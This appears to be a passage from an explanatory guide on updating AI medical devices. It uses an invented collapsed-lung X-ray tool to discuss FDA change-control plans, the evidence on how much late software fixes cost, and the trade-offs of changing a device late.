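Correcting both faults in one late update would cost about $250,000, compared with $461,000 for two separate updates, because the team would test, submit and install the update only once. A manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to hold back one correction until another is ready, even though the delay leaves patients exposed to the uncorrected fault.

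The table leaves out the harm to patients. Suppose each of the 50 hospitals takes 10,000 X-rays a year, and correcting both faults reduces the false flags that doctors act on from 50 to 25 per 10,000 X-rays. Each year of delay would then lead to about 1,250 unnecessary tests or treatments.

### When a change needs a new submission

A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The rule is broader for a device with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement, with some exceptions. The manufacturer still has to document changes that don't need a submission.

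Improvements can also count as significant changes. Both corrections to the collapsed-lung tool would probably need a new 510(k), because they are meant to change which flags doctors act on. This is a judgement about an invented device, and a real manufacturer would consult the FDA's separate guidance on software changes.

A manufacturer can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains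 when a change still needs a new submission.

A plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gave more detail on what might be suitable. A manufacturer should confirm these points in the 2025 text.

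| Type of change the FDA listed in 2024 | Possible example for the collapsed-lung tool |
|---|---|
| Measured performance | Retraining on new X-rays to reduce false flags |
| Inputs and compatibility | Accepting images from another make of X-ray machine |
| Certain changes in use and performance | Retraining to improve results for a group of patients already within the intended use |

Changes under the plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must not make that change under the plan.

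The FDA's examples show how narrow a plan is. In one, software flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube. The manufacturer retrains it on the same images to detect collapsed lungs as well, with equal sensitivity and specificity. The manufacturer still needs a new submission, because the plan did not include the change. In another example, the plan does include the change, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because it used a different method to establish the right answers for the test.

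### Putting the two corrections in a plan

A plan could be a good way to handle future prevalence corrections. The guidance allows changes to differ between hospitals if the manufacturer describes the conditions that call for them. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator-setting software for particular sites, then updates the labelling to explain how the model accounts for local prevalence.

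A plan for the collapsed-lung tool could include a similar procedure. The manufacturer would estimate the local prevalence, apply the formula, convert the threshold and compare the new figures with confirmed outcomes. At a hospital where 5% of patients had a collapsed lung, the message for a raw score of 90% would change from "about 8 of 100" to "about 32 of 100". The screen layout would stay the same. The team would have to test beforehand how doctors respond across the range of figures the plan allows.

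The "Accept" button is harder to include. The FDA's list does not mention interface changes, but the agency describes the list as incomplete, so they are not ruled out. The manufacturer would have to specify the new screen and how it would test it. The FDA suggests considering whether tests on stored data are sufficient or users need to interact with the device, and how to address clinical usability. A team that can already describe a better screen in that much detail should usually build it into the first release.

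A plan for future changes does not help a manufacturer that failed to foresee the change it needs. Agency staff explained in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional and that each applies only to the version of the device with which the FDA authorized it. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it must file a new submission for the device and establish the plan again. Changing the plan generally requires a submission too. If the manufacturer departs from an authorized plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it.

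### The evidence that late fixes cost more

The claim that late fixes cost many times more is much older than AI devices. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) dates it to 1976 and traces most later references to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm used data from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. His figures showed the cost of a fix rising about 100-fold before delivery in larger projects, and less steeply in small ones.

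A NASA conference paper by Stecklein reports a similar pattern for projects comparable to a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. NASA's archive number for the paper is from 2010, but Menzies and colleagues date it to 2004. The paper sets the cost of correcting a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1.

| Phase in which the team finds the error | Relative cost |
|---|---|
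| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Manufacturing or building | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and testing | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The last range is too wide for planning, since its upper end is more than 50 times its lower end. Menzies and colleagues also criticize the paper's review of earlier work. The paper lists nine sources as studies of error costs, but they found that only Boehm's book used real project data. Several of the others used invented examples.

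Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including 15 for medical devices. Developers had recorded their working time in minutes, the phase in which each fault arose and the phase in which they removed it. The table gives the results for faults that arose in the requirements.

| Where developers removed the fault | Median time | One fix in ten took longer than |
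|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design review | 10 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Unit test | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration test | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System test | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

The differences in this table were not statistically significant. The only significant difference across all the phases compared was that faults from the planning phase took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing, compared with 8 minutes in a requirements review. Fix times varied so much that a twofold or threefold rise may sometimes be real, but there was no sign of a 100-fold rise.

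The projects may not be typical. All the teams used a development method that emphasizes early reviews, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that created it. Most projects were also small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. The researchers could not check medical device projects separately because groups of similar projects were too small for a reliable analysis.

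More importantly for device makers, the data stop before delivery and count only developers' time, so they exclude repeated user studies, regulatory submissions and updates at hospitals. In the invented example, changing the code costs the same early or late, and most of the extra cost comes from those other items. The example is therefore compatible with Menzies and colleagues' results, although its 14-fold increase is an estimate based on assumptions.

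The claim that correcting a regulated device late means gathering evidence and seeking approval again is well founded, because it follows from how manufacturers test devices and regulators authorize them. Any fixed cost multiplier has much less support. None of the published figures above measures the cost of an interface fault in an AI device.

A 2025 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorization. This suggests that many problems emerge soon after release, but it does not show that interface design caused them, since recalls can also follow software crashes or hardware defects. A screen that encourages careless acceptance may also never lead to a recall, because the device appears to work as designed.

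### The case for changing a device late

Early testing is often a good investment. Under the assumptions above, finding the button fault at the prototype stage saves about $200,000, so a $5,000 formative trial pays for itself if one trial in 40 catches such a fault. But each further trial will probably find fewer new faults, and delaying the release leaves patients without the tool for longer. If the tool prevents 4.2 missed collapses per 10,000 X-rays, an eight-week delay at 50 hospitals means about 32 more missed collapses.

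Some faults appear only in real use. Doctors may take months to grow tired of false flags or to start relying on unflagged results. The FDA based its warning about stroke software on evidence of how hospitals were using it. A manufacturer that refused to change anything after release would avoid the cost of new tests but leave such faults in place.

Late changes can take little work if the manufacturer prepares for them. Suppose the FDA authorizes the collapsed-lung tool with a threshold that hospitals can adjust within a tested range. A hospital that is missing too many collapses could lower the threshold in minutes, without new software, though it would get more false flags.

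The on-screen messages would have to change with the threshold. At the lower threshold considered in the risk analysis, the tool would miss about 1 in 20 collapsed lungs instead of 1 in 10, and about 9 in 100 flags would be correct instead of 15 in 100. If the messages were fixed text, a two-minute change to the threshold would make them wrong. The software should therefore update these figures automatically, and the team should test how doctors respond at both ends of the threshold range before release.
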